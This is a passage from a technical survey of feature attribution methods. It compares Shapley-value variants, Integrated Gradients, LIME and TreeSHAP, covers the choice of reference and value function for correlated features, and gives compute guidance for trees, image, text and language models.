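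The failure has practical consequences. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training the same network from different random starting points can produce different parameters for the same function, and that the attributions should not change with them. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that relevance propagation could outperform every other method they tested at locating the relevant part of an image, but only with carefully chosen rules. The results were also sensitive to the architecture and to how the model was implemented.

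### Which methods satisfy which axioms

In the table, "yes" means the axiom holds for every model the method can handle, and "no" means it can fail. "Limit" means it holds in the limit as the number of sampled subsets grows. The Shapley rows assume the interventional value function, and the relevance propagation row assumes the rule that gives constants no share.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity | Consistency | Implementation invariance |
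|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equal values only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient | No | No | Yes | Equal values only | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relevance propagation | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
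| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LIME | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Other SHAP estimators can behave differently from Kernel SHAP. Deep SHAP, for example, uses DeepLIFT's rules and shares its failure of implementation invariance.

Integrated Gradients fails consistency because it depends on the model's behavior between the baseline and the input, which v does not include. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the models min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 have the same v, but Integrated Gradients gives x₂ an attribution of 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

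DeepLIFT and relevance propagation fail the null player axiom because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The axiom requires zero attribution for any input that never affects the output. Networks A and B compute the same function of x₁ and x₂, so the network A − B + x₃ always returns x₃. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, both methods still attribute −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

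Grad-CAM makes heatmaps from a late layer of an image network. It computes one weight for each of the layer's feature maps and applies that weight across the whole image. Rao and colleagues tested it on grids of four pictures, after cutting connections in the network so that each class score depended on only one picture. In a grid with two butterflies, Grad-CAM still highlighted the one that could not have affected the score.

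LIME satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the model's outputs, but its limit on the number of terms can make it drop one of two interchangeable features.

### When irrelevant features get the credit

An attribution can satisfy every axiom and still not match what a reader means by importance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give a simple model with two features:

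| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

At the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 3, and x₂ makes no difference as long as x₁ stays at 1. Huang and Marques-Silva look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction when held at their current values, and that lose that guarantee if any feature is removed. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here the only such set is x₁ alone, so x₂ is irrelevant.

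The Shapley values reverse this. If all four inputs are equally likely, the mean output is 2.5. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3, while learning it second lowers it from 3.5 to 3. These changes cancel, so x₁ gets 0. Learning x₂ first adds 1 and learning it second adds nothing, so x₂ gets the average, 0.5, which is all of the credit.

The problem also occurs when the output is just 0 or 1, so it isn't limited to examples like this one, where the outputs are class labels and averaging them may seem meaningless. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a model that returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ otherwise. At the input (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

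Huang and Marques-Silva also checked two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) in a tree that diagnoses meningococcal disease, and for 82 of 486 (about 17%) in a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. The inputs are all the possible combinations of feature values, and the calculations treat them as equally likely, so these percentages don't measure how often the problem would affect real patients.

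None of these cases violates the axioms. The null player axiom covers only features that never change v, and in the two-feature model, x₂ changes v when x₁ is unknown.

In the medical tree, a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction can receive an attribution of greater magnitude than a relevant one. The tree predicts disease for a patient over five with no petechiae, which are small spots caused by bleeding under the skin. Petechiae are irrelevant here because the prediction would be the same if the patient had them, yet their absence gets −0.14, compared with 0.04 for the absence of vomiting, which is relevant. Petechiae alone guarantee a prediction of disease in this tree, so their absence lowers the output relative to the average. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the average, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the prediction depends on.

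Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They reply that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, and point out that no minimal set of changes that alters the prediction includes such a feature. This is a good argument against using Shapley values to find what would change a prediction, but a much weaker one against using them to divide up a prediction's difference from the average.

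In later work by the same group, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the problem solely to the value function, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes a replacement based on sufficient sets of features. If v(S) is 1 when S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, x₁ receives all the attribution in the two-feature model. However, Huang and Marques-Silva argue in their first paper that for one class of Boolean circuits, no efficient algorithm can compute scores that respect relevance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

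### Local approximations and their neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, compare methods without relying on the axioms. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model g to the original model f over some neighbourhood of the input:

g* = the linear g with the smallest average error over the neighbourhood

The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they approximate the model and in the type of error they minimise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the model's slopes, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients matches slopes at points between a zero baseline and the input. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off, with different weights, and match the model's outputs. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM do not fit this description.

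Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the worst-case error of the best linear model over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation's error is at least d and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it.

In the loan example, d is 0.05, and the LIME fit described earlier is off by exactly 0.05 for all four possible applicants. A linear model based on the gradient is exact for the applicant with both problems, but it predicts −0.1 for someone with neither, an error of 0.2. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Even when d is positive, the theorem does not show that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone.

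The experiments are more directly useful, and they show that which methods did best depended largely on the test. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization life expectancy data, then altered the features each method ranked as unimportant. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

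Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by checking whether it recovers the weights of a linear model. With continuous features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass. Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, measured from the reference. These products are worse at describing the model's slope, but they are what someone needs to divide a difference in output among the features. The check therefore favours methods that describe the slope.

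### How much weight axioms deserve

Axioms are most useful for ruling methods out. An insurer that wants to break a premium into parts needs completeness, and a team comparing attributions across retrained networks needs implementation invariance. An auditor checking for direct use of a forbidden feature needs a method that gives no credit to features the model ignores. This requirement rules out Grad-CAM and conditional Shapley values.

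Theoretical guarantees are much less useful for choosing among the methods that remain. Interventional and conditional Shapley values satisfy the same Shapley axioms, each for its own value function, and they still conflict. This counts against Sarpong and Commey's argument that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Satisfying more axioms does not make a method better for every purpose. For example, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to complete and linear methods, but not to the plain gradient. A reviewer who reads that a method "satisfies the Shapley axioms" should ask which value function it uses and why that function suits the question.

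## Choosing the reference when features are correlated

The loan applicant with a missed payment and high debt (M = D = 1) has received three different pairs of attributions for the same score of 0.8. The table lists them, along with the value function's output for each set of known features.

| Value function and reference | Nothing known | M known | D known | Both known | M gets | D gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
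| Interventional, past applicants | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Conditional, past applicants | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Single baseline, M = D = 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the conditional row, 80% of past applicants with a missed payment also have high debt, so knowing M gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The two attributions are closer together here because a missed payment is also evidence about the debt. Each row is a correct answer to a different question.

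### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose a simpler model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. Each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the two match 90% of the time. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1, while the mean output is 0.5.

With the interventional rule, knowing x₂ leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 0.5. With the conditional rule, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.9, because x₁ is then probably 1 as well. Learning x₂ adds 0.4 before x₁ is known and nothing afterward, so x₂ gets the average, 0.2, and x₁ gets 0.3.

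Janzing and colleagues object to giving x₂ any credit. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real-world quantities affect one another. High debt may lead people to miss payments, but entering a different debt into the model does not change the entry for missed payments. They would therefore measure an input's effect by setting its value and leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as the interventional rule does.

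*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) instead uses the conditional expectation for v(S), because it predicts the model's output from the known features with the smallest squared error. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds that two models that agree on all realistic data get the same conditional values. Their interventional values can differ, because these also depend on inputs that never occur.

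Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because each side measured errors against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, which is the interventional value. Aas and colleagues treated the exact conditional values as correct.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. To illustrate a case where the model itself matters, they fitted a logistic regression to data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set each applicant's features to their means one at a time, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the order came from interventional Shapley values. This result was guaranteed because, in a linear model, setting a feature to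 its mean subtracts exactly its interventional Shapley value from the log-odds.

Their other case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real gene-expression data and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values because they gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

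Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Interventional values for the elastic net did about as well as conditional values had done for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours on a laptop. For a study of the data, it makes sense to try a model that spreads weight over correlated features before computing conditional values.

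Conditional values also describe the data only as well as the model does. Frye and colleagues show that if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, these values reflect how well each feature predicts the outcome. Even then, they measure association, so a gene can get credit only because it is correlated with one that affects the outcome.

An audit of what a model uses needs interventional values. Chen and colleagues trained a model that did not use body mass index to predict death within five years, and conditional values still gave body mass index credit. Such credit can alert an auditor that other inputs carry information about a sensitive feature, but it does not show that the model uses that feature.

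Frye and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer conditional values. They retrained an income model to suppress its dependence on sex, and its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two models were similar. They conclude that interventional values can hide bias. But the retraining removed the model's direct use of sex, and the value of zero correctly reflects that. An auditor can detect indirect use by comparing the scores of men and women, as with race and COMPAS.

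A third option is available if the causal relations between the features are known. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes values that include a feature's indirect effects through other features. Suppose that high debt causes missed payments and that nothing else links the two. Setting D to 1 then makes a missed payment more likely, so v is 0.70, but setting M to 1 leaves debt unchanged, so v is 0.60. Debt gets 0.235 and the missed payment gets 0.135, which reverses their order. These attributions depend on the causal assumption being correct.

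### Inputs unlike the training data

Interventional filling-in combines values from different people. In the loan example, half of the filled-in applicants with a missed payment don't have high debt, compared with 20% of real applicants with a missed payment. With more features, many combinations may be impossible, and training doesn't determine the model's output for them.

Frye and colleagues built a test where this matters. Each record had 20 features, normally all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit.

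Interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. They failed because the filling-in mixed records whose hidden value was 0 with records whose hidden value was 1, which created new outliers. Conditional values made far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues computed them from the true distribution, which is not known in practice.

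Someone can also exploit this weakness to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models whose predictions on realistic inputs depend only on a sensitive feature, such as race. Changing these models' predictions on unrealistic inputs was enough to remove that feature's interventional credit. An auditor who does not trust the model's owner therefore also needs to test the model on realistic records.

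Unrealistic inputs are not always a problem. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, point out that a model's behaviour outside its training data can itself be of interest. For example, a bank might want to know how its model would treat an unusual applicant.

### The cost of estimating conditional values

Conditional filling-in avoids most unrealistic inputs but requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every set of known features. With ten yes-or-no features, the data may contain enough matching records to estimate these distributions directly. If the features are continuous, there may be no exact matches, so the distributions have to be estimated with another model, which introduces its own errors.

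Aas and colleagues compared several estimators on simulated data with ten correlated features whose distributions were skewed and had extreme values. The table shows each estimator's mean absolute error against the exact conditional values.

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, which assumes independence | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution | 0.526 |
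| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Weighted average over similar records | 0.307 |
| Similar records for up to three known features, normal distribution for more | 0.199 |

The estimator that assumes a normal distribution generally worked best when the features followed one, but averaging over similar records did better when the features formed two separate clusters.

With real data, the true conditional values are unknown, but Frye and colleagues give a way to compare estimators. They hide some features of a held-out record, estimate v from the rest, and measure the squared distance between that estimate and the model's output for the full record. The true conditional expectation has the lowest possible average error. For a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they could calculate that minimum as 0.0436. A network trained directly to estimate v had an average error of 0.0441, compared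 with 0.0536 for a generative model of the data and 0.0634 for interventional filling-in.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, many people use path-dependent TreeSHAP, which follows neither rule. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) call it the most widely used variant of SHAP for these models. XGBoost includes an implementation, which the SHAP package calls to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

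The algorithm is fast because it needs no background data, only the counts of training examples stored in the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch the input takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples at that split that went down it.

Those shares depend on the splits higher in the tree. Suppose a tree reproduces the loan model and splits on M first. If only M is known, the algorithm enters the M = 1 branch, where 80% of training examples have high debt, and returns the conditional value of 0.72. If only D is known, it gives the two M branches equal weight and returns the interventional value of 0.55. The attributions are 0.27 for M and 0.10 for D. If the tree splits on D first, they are 0.135 for M and 0.235 for D. Both trees make the same prediction for every applicant, so the method violates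 implementation invariance.

Liu and colleagues give an example where even the sign of a feature's path-dependent value differs between two trees with identical predictions. The value is 4.25 for one tree and −1.25 for the other. The feature's interventional and conditional values are 1.5 for both trees, so the path-dependent values match neither definition.

Liu and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.3 and found that more data did not reduce the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP, measured against interventional values. In simulations by Aas and colleagues, path-dependent TreeSHAP was no better at estimating conditional values. Liu and colleagues also used 96 real datasets to compare two ways of calculating the separate and joint effects that make up SHAP values. On 33 of them, the path-dependent algorithm's importance scores differed by more than 30% from those calculated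 with the full background data.

Speed is now a weaker reason to accept these errors. Liu and colleagues' FastPD algorithm computes interventional values exactly for a given background sample. Its running time grows with the number of cases plus the number of background records, rather than their product. For tree models, an interventional algorithm with an explicit background sample is the safer choice.

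### Baselines for images, text and sequences

A single baseline makes sense when there is one obvious alternative, such as an applicant with neither problem. An average can be an unrealistic baseline. Setting M and D to their means of 0.5 gives an applicant who has missed half a payment, and the model's output for this applicant is 0.40, while its average output is 0.43.

A common baseline for images is black. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels "dog". Shapley values for a picture of a dog would then partly reflect the classifier's response to black pixels. With both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a black baseline also gives no credit to pixels that are already black, because they already match the baseline. This makes black a poor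 choice if the object is black.

Sarpong and Commey list more structured baselines, including a blurred image, a paraphrase of a sentence and, for proteins, an isoelectric sequence. Each of these changes what the attribution explains. A blurred image keeps the broad areas of colour, so the attribution mostly explains the effect of detail. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the attribution explains the effect of the wording and does little to show why a model classifies a review as negative. It helps to run the model on any baseline first, because a "blank" image that gets a high score for the class in question is not a neutral starting point.

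In tabular data, zero may not mean "absent". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on data for risk decisions such as lending. The feature rankings from a baseline of zeros agreed poorly with those from versions that used background data.

### Contrast groups

Someone who was refused a loan may want to know how they differ from people who got one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues include versions that answer questions like this by restricting the background data to records with a particular output.

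Of the loan applicants below the lender's risk limit of 0.35, 80% have neither problem and 20% have only high debt. Their average risk is 0.14. With this group as the reference, the interventional values are 0.42 for the missed payment and 0.24 for the debt. The missed payment's share of the total attribution rises from 57% to 64% because nobody in the approved group has missed a payment.

A contrast group can also reduce a feature's credit to zero. If the reference contains only people who have missed a payment, the missed payment gets 0 and high debt gets the whole difference of 0.08. Similarly, comparing women only with other women removes all direct credit for sex. Anyone checking for discrimination should therefore use a reference in which the sensitive feature varies.

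In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) worry that a background covering the whole population can mislead about subgroups, such as patients who respond differently to a treatment. They propose making small random changes to the case being explained and crediting each feature by how much knowing its value reduces the variation in the model's output. The resulting attributions describe the model's behaviour near that case, but they no longer add up to a difference in score, so they cannot explain why an applicant's risk is higher than average.

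### Grouping correlated features

If nobody needs to separate two correlated features, combining them avoids much of the problem. In the example where the model ignores x₂, the two features together get 0.5 under either rule. In the loan example, M and D together get 0.37.

Aas and colleagues group features by the strength of their rank correlation, whether positive or negative, and add up the Shapley values in each group. They suggest forming the groups once for the whole dataset, so that explanations of different cases can be compared. Grouping can reveal effects that a list of the top ten features would miss, because several features with small attributions may matter a lot together.

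Grouping features does not remove every disagreement between attribution methods. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 features of a mortgage-default model into 12 groups. For one customer, their conditional estimate showed one group raising the risk the most, while Kernel SHAP showed the same group lowering it the most.

Another approach is to treat each group as a single player in the Shapley calculation. The group's attribution can then differ from the sum of its features' individual attributions. For example, if a model multiplies three features that are all 1, and the baseline is 0, each feature gets 1/3, so two of them sum to 2/3, but the same two get 1/2 as a single player. Treating the group as one player also lets the software replace all its features with values from the same background record, which avoids impossible combinations within the group. But a sensitive feature should stay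 on its own, since grouping would hide its contribution.

### Probabilities or log-odds

For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the raw score is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the applicant's interventional values are 1.03 for the missed payment and 0.81 for the debt. The reference also changes, because the average log-odds of past applicants correspond to a risk of 39% instead of 43%.

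A feature's importance can look very different depending on the scale. Raising a risk from 50% to 91% changes the log-odds about as much as raising it from 98% to 99.8%, but it changes the probability more than 20 times as much.

Aas and colleagues note that some of a probability's attributions can add up to less than 0 or more than 1, which makes log-odds the more natural scale for addition. But people find log-odds hard to interpret, and Aas and colleagues consider the choice of scale practical rather than mathematical. Probabilities suit a lender that sets prices by expected losses, while log-odds suit a developer checking a logistic regression, because that model is additive in log-odds.

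### A procedure for choosing

1. Write the question as a comparison, such as "Why is this applicant's risk 0.8, when the average for approved applicants is 0.14?" This determines the reference. Check that the features of interest vary within it, or differ from it if it is a single baseline.
2. Choose the output scale on which people will use the result.
3. Measure how strongly the features depend on each other. If they are close to independent, use the interventional rule, because the conditional one would give nearly the same values at a higher cost. Otherwise, group features that nobody needs to separate.
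4. To explain or audit the model, use interventional values. To study the data, first try a model that spreads weight over correlated features, and then consider conditional values. Use causal values only if there is good evidence for the causal relations.
5. Check the filling-in. For interventional values, compare the model's outputs on filled-in inputs with its outputs on real ones, and treat the attributions with caution if they look very different. For conditional values, run the held-out test described above.
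6. Repeat the calculation with every other reference, value function and scale that would have been reasonable for the question. Use the same large background sample where possible, so that sampling noise does not look like sensitivity to the choice. Report only the conclusions that survive.

For the loan applicant, debt and the missed payment both raise the risk in every version whose reference includes people without missed payments. The missed payment ranks first with the interventional rule, the conditional rule, the zero baseline and the approved group, but its lead over debt varies from 0.02 to 0.18. Debt ranks first if it causes missed payments and the question is about total effects. A report could safely say that both raised the score, but it should name the reference and the value function before saying which mattered more.

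## Matching the method to the model and the data

The reference and the value function define the numbers to compute. The best way to compute them depends mostly on the model. Decision trees allow fast exact calculation, neural networks provide gradients, and a model behind an API may return only its outputs. In the compute requirements that follow, a model call is one run of the model on one input.

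### Tree ensembles

For random forests and boosted trees, the first choice is exact interventional SHAP with an explicit background sample. Each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so an algorithm can compute Shapley values leaf by leaf and add them up. This requires no model calls, and the only sampling error comes from the choice of background records.

Computing time used to limit the number of background records. The SHAP package compares every explained case with every background record, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that it allows only 100 background records. Newer algorithms first count how many background records follow each pattern of splits, so they don't have to compare every pair. In *WOODELF-HD*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) explained 118,108 transactions in a fraud dataset against a background of 472,432. Their algorithm took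 104 seconds with 100 trees of depth 12. They estimated that the SHAP package would take 97 days, extrapolating from a background of ten records. At depth 21, their algorithm took three hours, because part of the work doubles with each extra level.

If the trees are too deep for the available memory, the same calculation can be run with about 100 background records. The typical mistake is to compute path-dependent values by accident, because XGBoost's built-in function returns them. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, the version that Wettenstein and colleagues contributed to XGBoost, is up to 10.6 times faster than the old one on a CPU. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) is faster still on a GPU, taking 0.41 milliseconds instead of 1.33 for one prediction from a single tree. With either method, the values still depend on how the tree is arranged.

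### Other tabular models

A linear model needs no special method, because each feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. For other models with up to eight features, it is practical to compute Shapley values exactly by evaluating every subset of features, at most 256 in total. With more features, the values usually have to be estimated.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, improve on Kernel SHAP by replacing its linear regression with boosted trees. Their method, Tree MSR, fits the trees to the value function on sampled subsets and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of whatever the trees failed to fit and adds them to the trees' values. With 40 evaluations of the value function per feature, its mean squared error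 over eight datasets was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, which also uses linear regression but samples the subsets more efficiently.

Tree MSR had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight datasets. But on the larger datasets the model being explained was a random forest, which boosted trees should be good at imitating. Tree MSR did worse than Kernel SHAP when there were few evaluations, so Leverage SHAP is the safer choice in that case.

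A model with 20 features needs 800 evaluations at this rate. Each evaluation takes one model call with a single baseline but 100 calls with 100 background records, for a total of 80,000 calls. If that is too slow and the model is a neural network, Integrated Gradients averaged over background records is the fallback.

Tabular foundation models can be especially slow to explain. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP and 0.06 seconds for ShapPFN, a foundation model trained to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. The two sets of values agreed closely (R² = 0.963), but ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so it cannot explain a different model already in use. Foundation models can also help explain other models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN estimated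 conditional Shapley values better than existing methods in many cases, particularly for smooth models.

### A tabular benchmark with known answers

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on synthetic data generated from known formulas. Each dataset had 5,000 records and 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. Katakam trained one type of neural network on each dataset and repeated everything with four random seeds. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the correct ones, ignoring signs.

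| Method | Linear formula | Few relevant features, nonlinear | Products of features | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 14–15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient by a matrix that strengthens the directions in which the model's output varies most across the training data. It had the best rank correlation on all three tasks, but LIME was better at identifying the top features on the linear task.

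The scoring favours methods based on slopes. On the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defined a feature's correct attribution as the formula's slope with respect to that feature, times the feature's value. For x₀x₁ + x₂ with all three features equal to 1, this gives each feature a credit of 1. An exact Shapley calculation with a baseline of 0 would score lower, because it splits the credit for the product between x₀ and x₁, giving values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

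No method was consistently best on real data. Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their means, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. On a census income dataset, Integrated Gradients did best and AGOP-IxG did worst. On a credit card default dataset, LIME did best. But all five methods scored about 0.4, within 0.01 of each other.

### Image networks

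A plain gradient works badly on many image networks because of saturation. Once a network has strong evidence for a class, a little more evidence hardly changes the output. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, but its slope at the input is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to x.

But half of that rise occurs before x reaches 0.14. If x were brightness, much of the attribution would come from nearly black images. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, use functions of two inputs to show the resulting problem. They moved a bump in the function around a circle, always far from the input being explained. The attribution changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that input.

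They also compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One test gradually restored the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, or blurred them in the original, and measured the effect on the class score. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the best method depended on whether the ranking used signs:

| Method | Pixels ranked by size of attribution | Pixels ranked by positive attribution only |
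|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Expected Gradients (averages over many baselines) | 0.085 | 0.086 |

SmoothGrad is useful for finding influential areas but poor at distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, fades the image in from a baseline while adding random noise that shrinks along the way. It then attributes the change in the model's average output over the noisy images. Reveal-IG was best or second best on every measure, but it needed 500 noisy samples per image.

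Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines is a sensible first choice because it is widely available and the signs of its attributions are informative. It typically takes 50 or more gradient evaluations per baseline. If gradients are unavailable, an alternative is to cover one patch of the image at a time, which takes 196 model calls for 16-pixel patches of a 224-pixel image.

### Text classifiers

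For short texts, removing each word in turn takes little compute and shows exactly how each removal changes the model's output. This method fails when evidence is repeated. If a review says "awful" and "terrible", removing either word alone may change nothing, and both words then get a score of zero.

Kernel SHAP and LIME can detect this by removing several words at once, but they need enough samples. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared LIME's word rankings from smaller samples with those from 1,024 samples. In one set of tests, the rank correlation was 0.62 for the smallest sample count and 0.79 for the largest below 1,024. About 1,000 model calls per text is therefore a reasonable minimum.

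### Large language models: features and outputs

A language model reads text as word pieces called tokens, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 possible features. Single tokens can help a developer find a stray instruction. Sentences are better for checking a claim, and whole documents are better for deciding which retrieved source to credit or remove.

For generated text, the user also has to choose a single number to use as the output. The usual choice is the log-probability of a fixed response, which is the sum of each token's log-probability given the prompt and the earlier tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies how this number changes when part of the prompt is missing. If it is −2 with a document and −5 without it, the response is e³ (about 20) times less likely without the document.

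*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) points out that removing a document and rescoring the response takes relatively little compute, because the model only scores existing text. The study also keeps each document's label fixed. Otherwise, removing document 2 would renumber document 3 as document 2, and the citations in the response would become less likely just because the numbering had changed.

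The log-probability of a whole response also reflects its wording and style. To explain one fact, it is better to score only the tokens that first state it, because a second mention may follow from the first regardless of what the documents contain. Written reasoning causes a similar problem. If the final answer follows from the reasoning, removing a document while keeping the reasoning fixed may have almost no effect on the answer's score.

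One solution is to trace the answer back to a step in the reasoning, and then trace that step back to the documents. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations with AI agents, where the source may be several turns back. In its tests with ContextCite, a method based on removing text, tracing backwards improved every measure for all four models.

### Large language models: methods and costs

The simplest method leaves out one document at a time, which takes six scoring calls for five documents. As with text classifiers, it fails when documents repeat each other. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −1 with either or both of two documents and −7 with neither. Removing either one alone doesn't change the log-probability, so both documents score 0, but their Shapley values are 3 each. With five documents, Shapley values take only 32 calls, so they are a good first choice.

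Attributing a response to a long context requires approximation. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a sparse linear model to the resulting log-probabilities, much as LIME does. In one of the *Tokengeist* datasets, the median conversation had 77 sentences, but ContextCite used only 64 removals. With fewer removals than weights to estimate, it gave most sentences a weight of zero. It makes sense to attribute the response to whole documents first, and then to sentences within the most important ones.

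In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose which part of the context to remove next based on the results so far. Their method needed up to 30% fewer model calls than existing approaches to produce attributions of equal or better quality. It also works through an API that returns token probabilities.

Gradients can score every token with a single backward pass, but they can underestimate the effect of deleting text, for the same reason as in saturated image networks. Liaw and colleagues correct for this by also estimating higher-order derivatives in random directions. For an error proportional to ε, the number of model calls grows with √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on prompt length. This expression is about 215 for ε = 0.01, but the actual number of calls also depends on a constant factor, and each call takes more computation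 than an ordinary one. The guarantee holds only if interactions among many tokens have little effect. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

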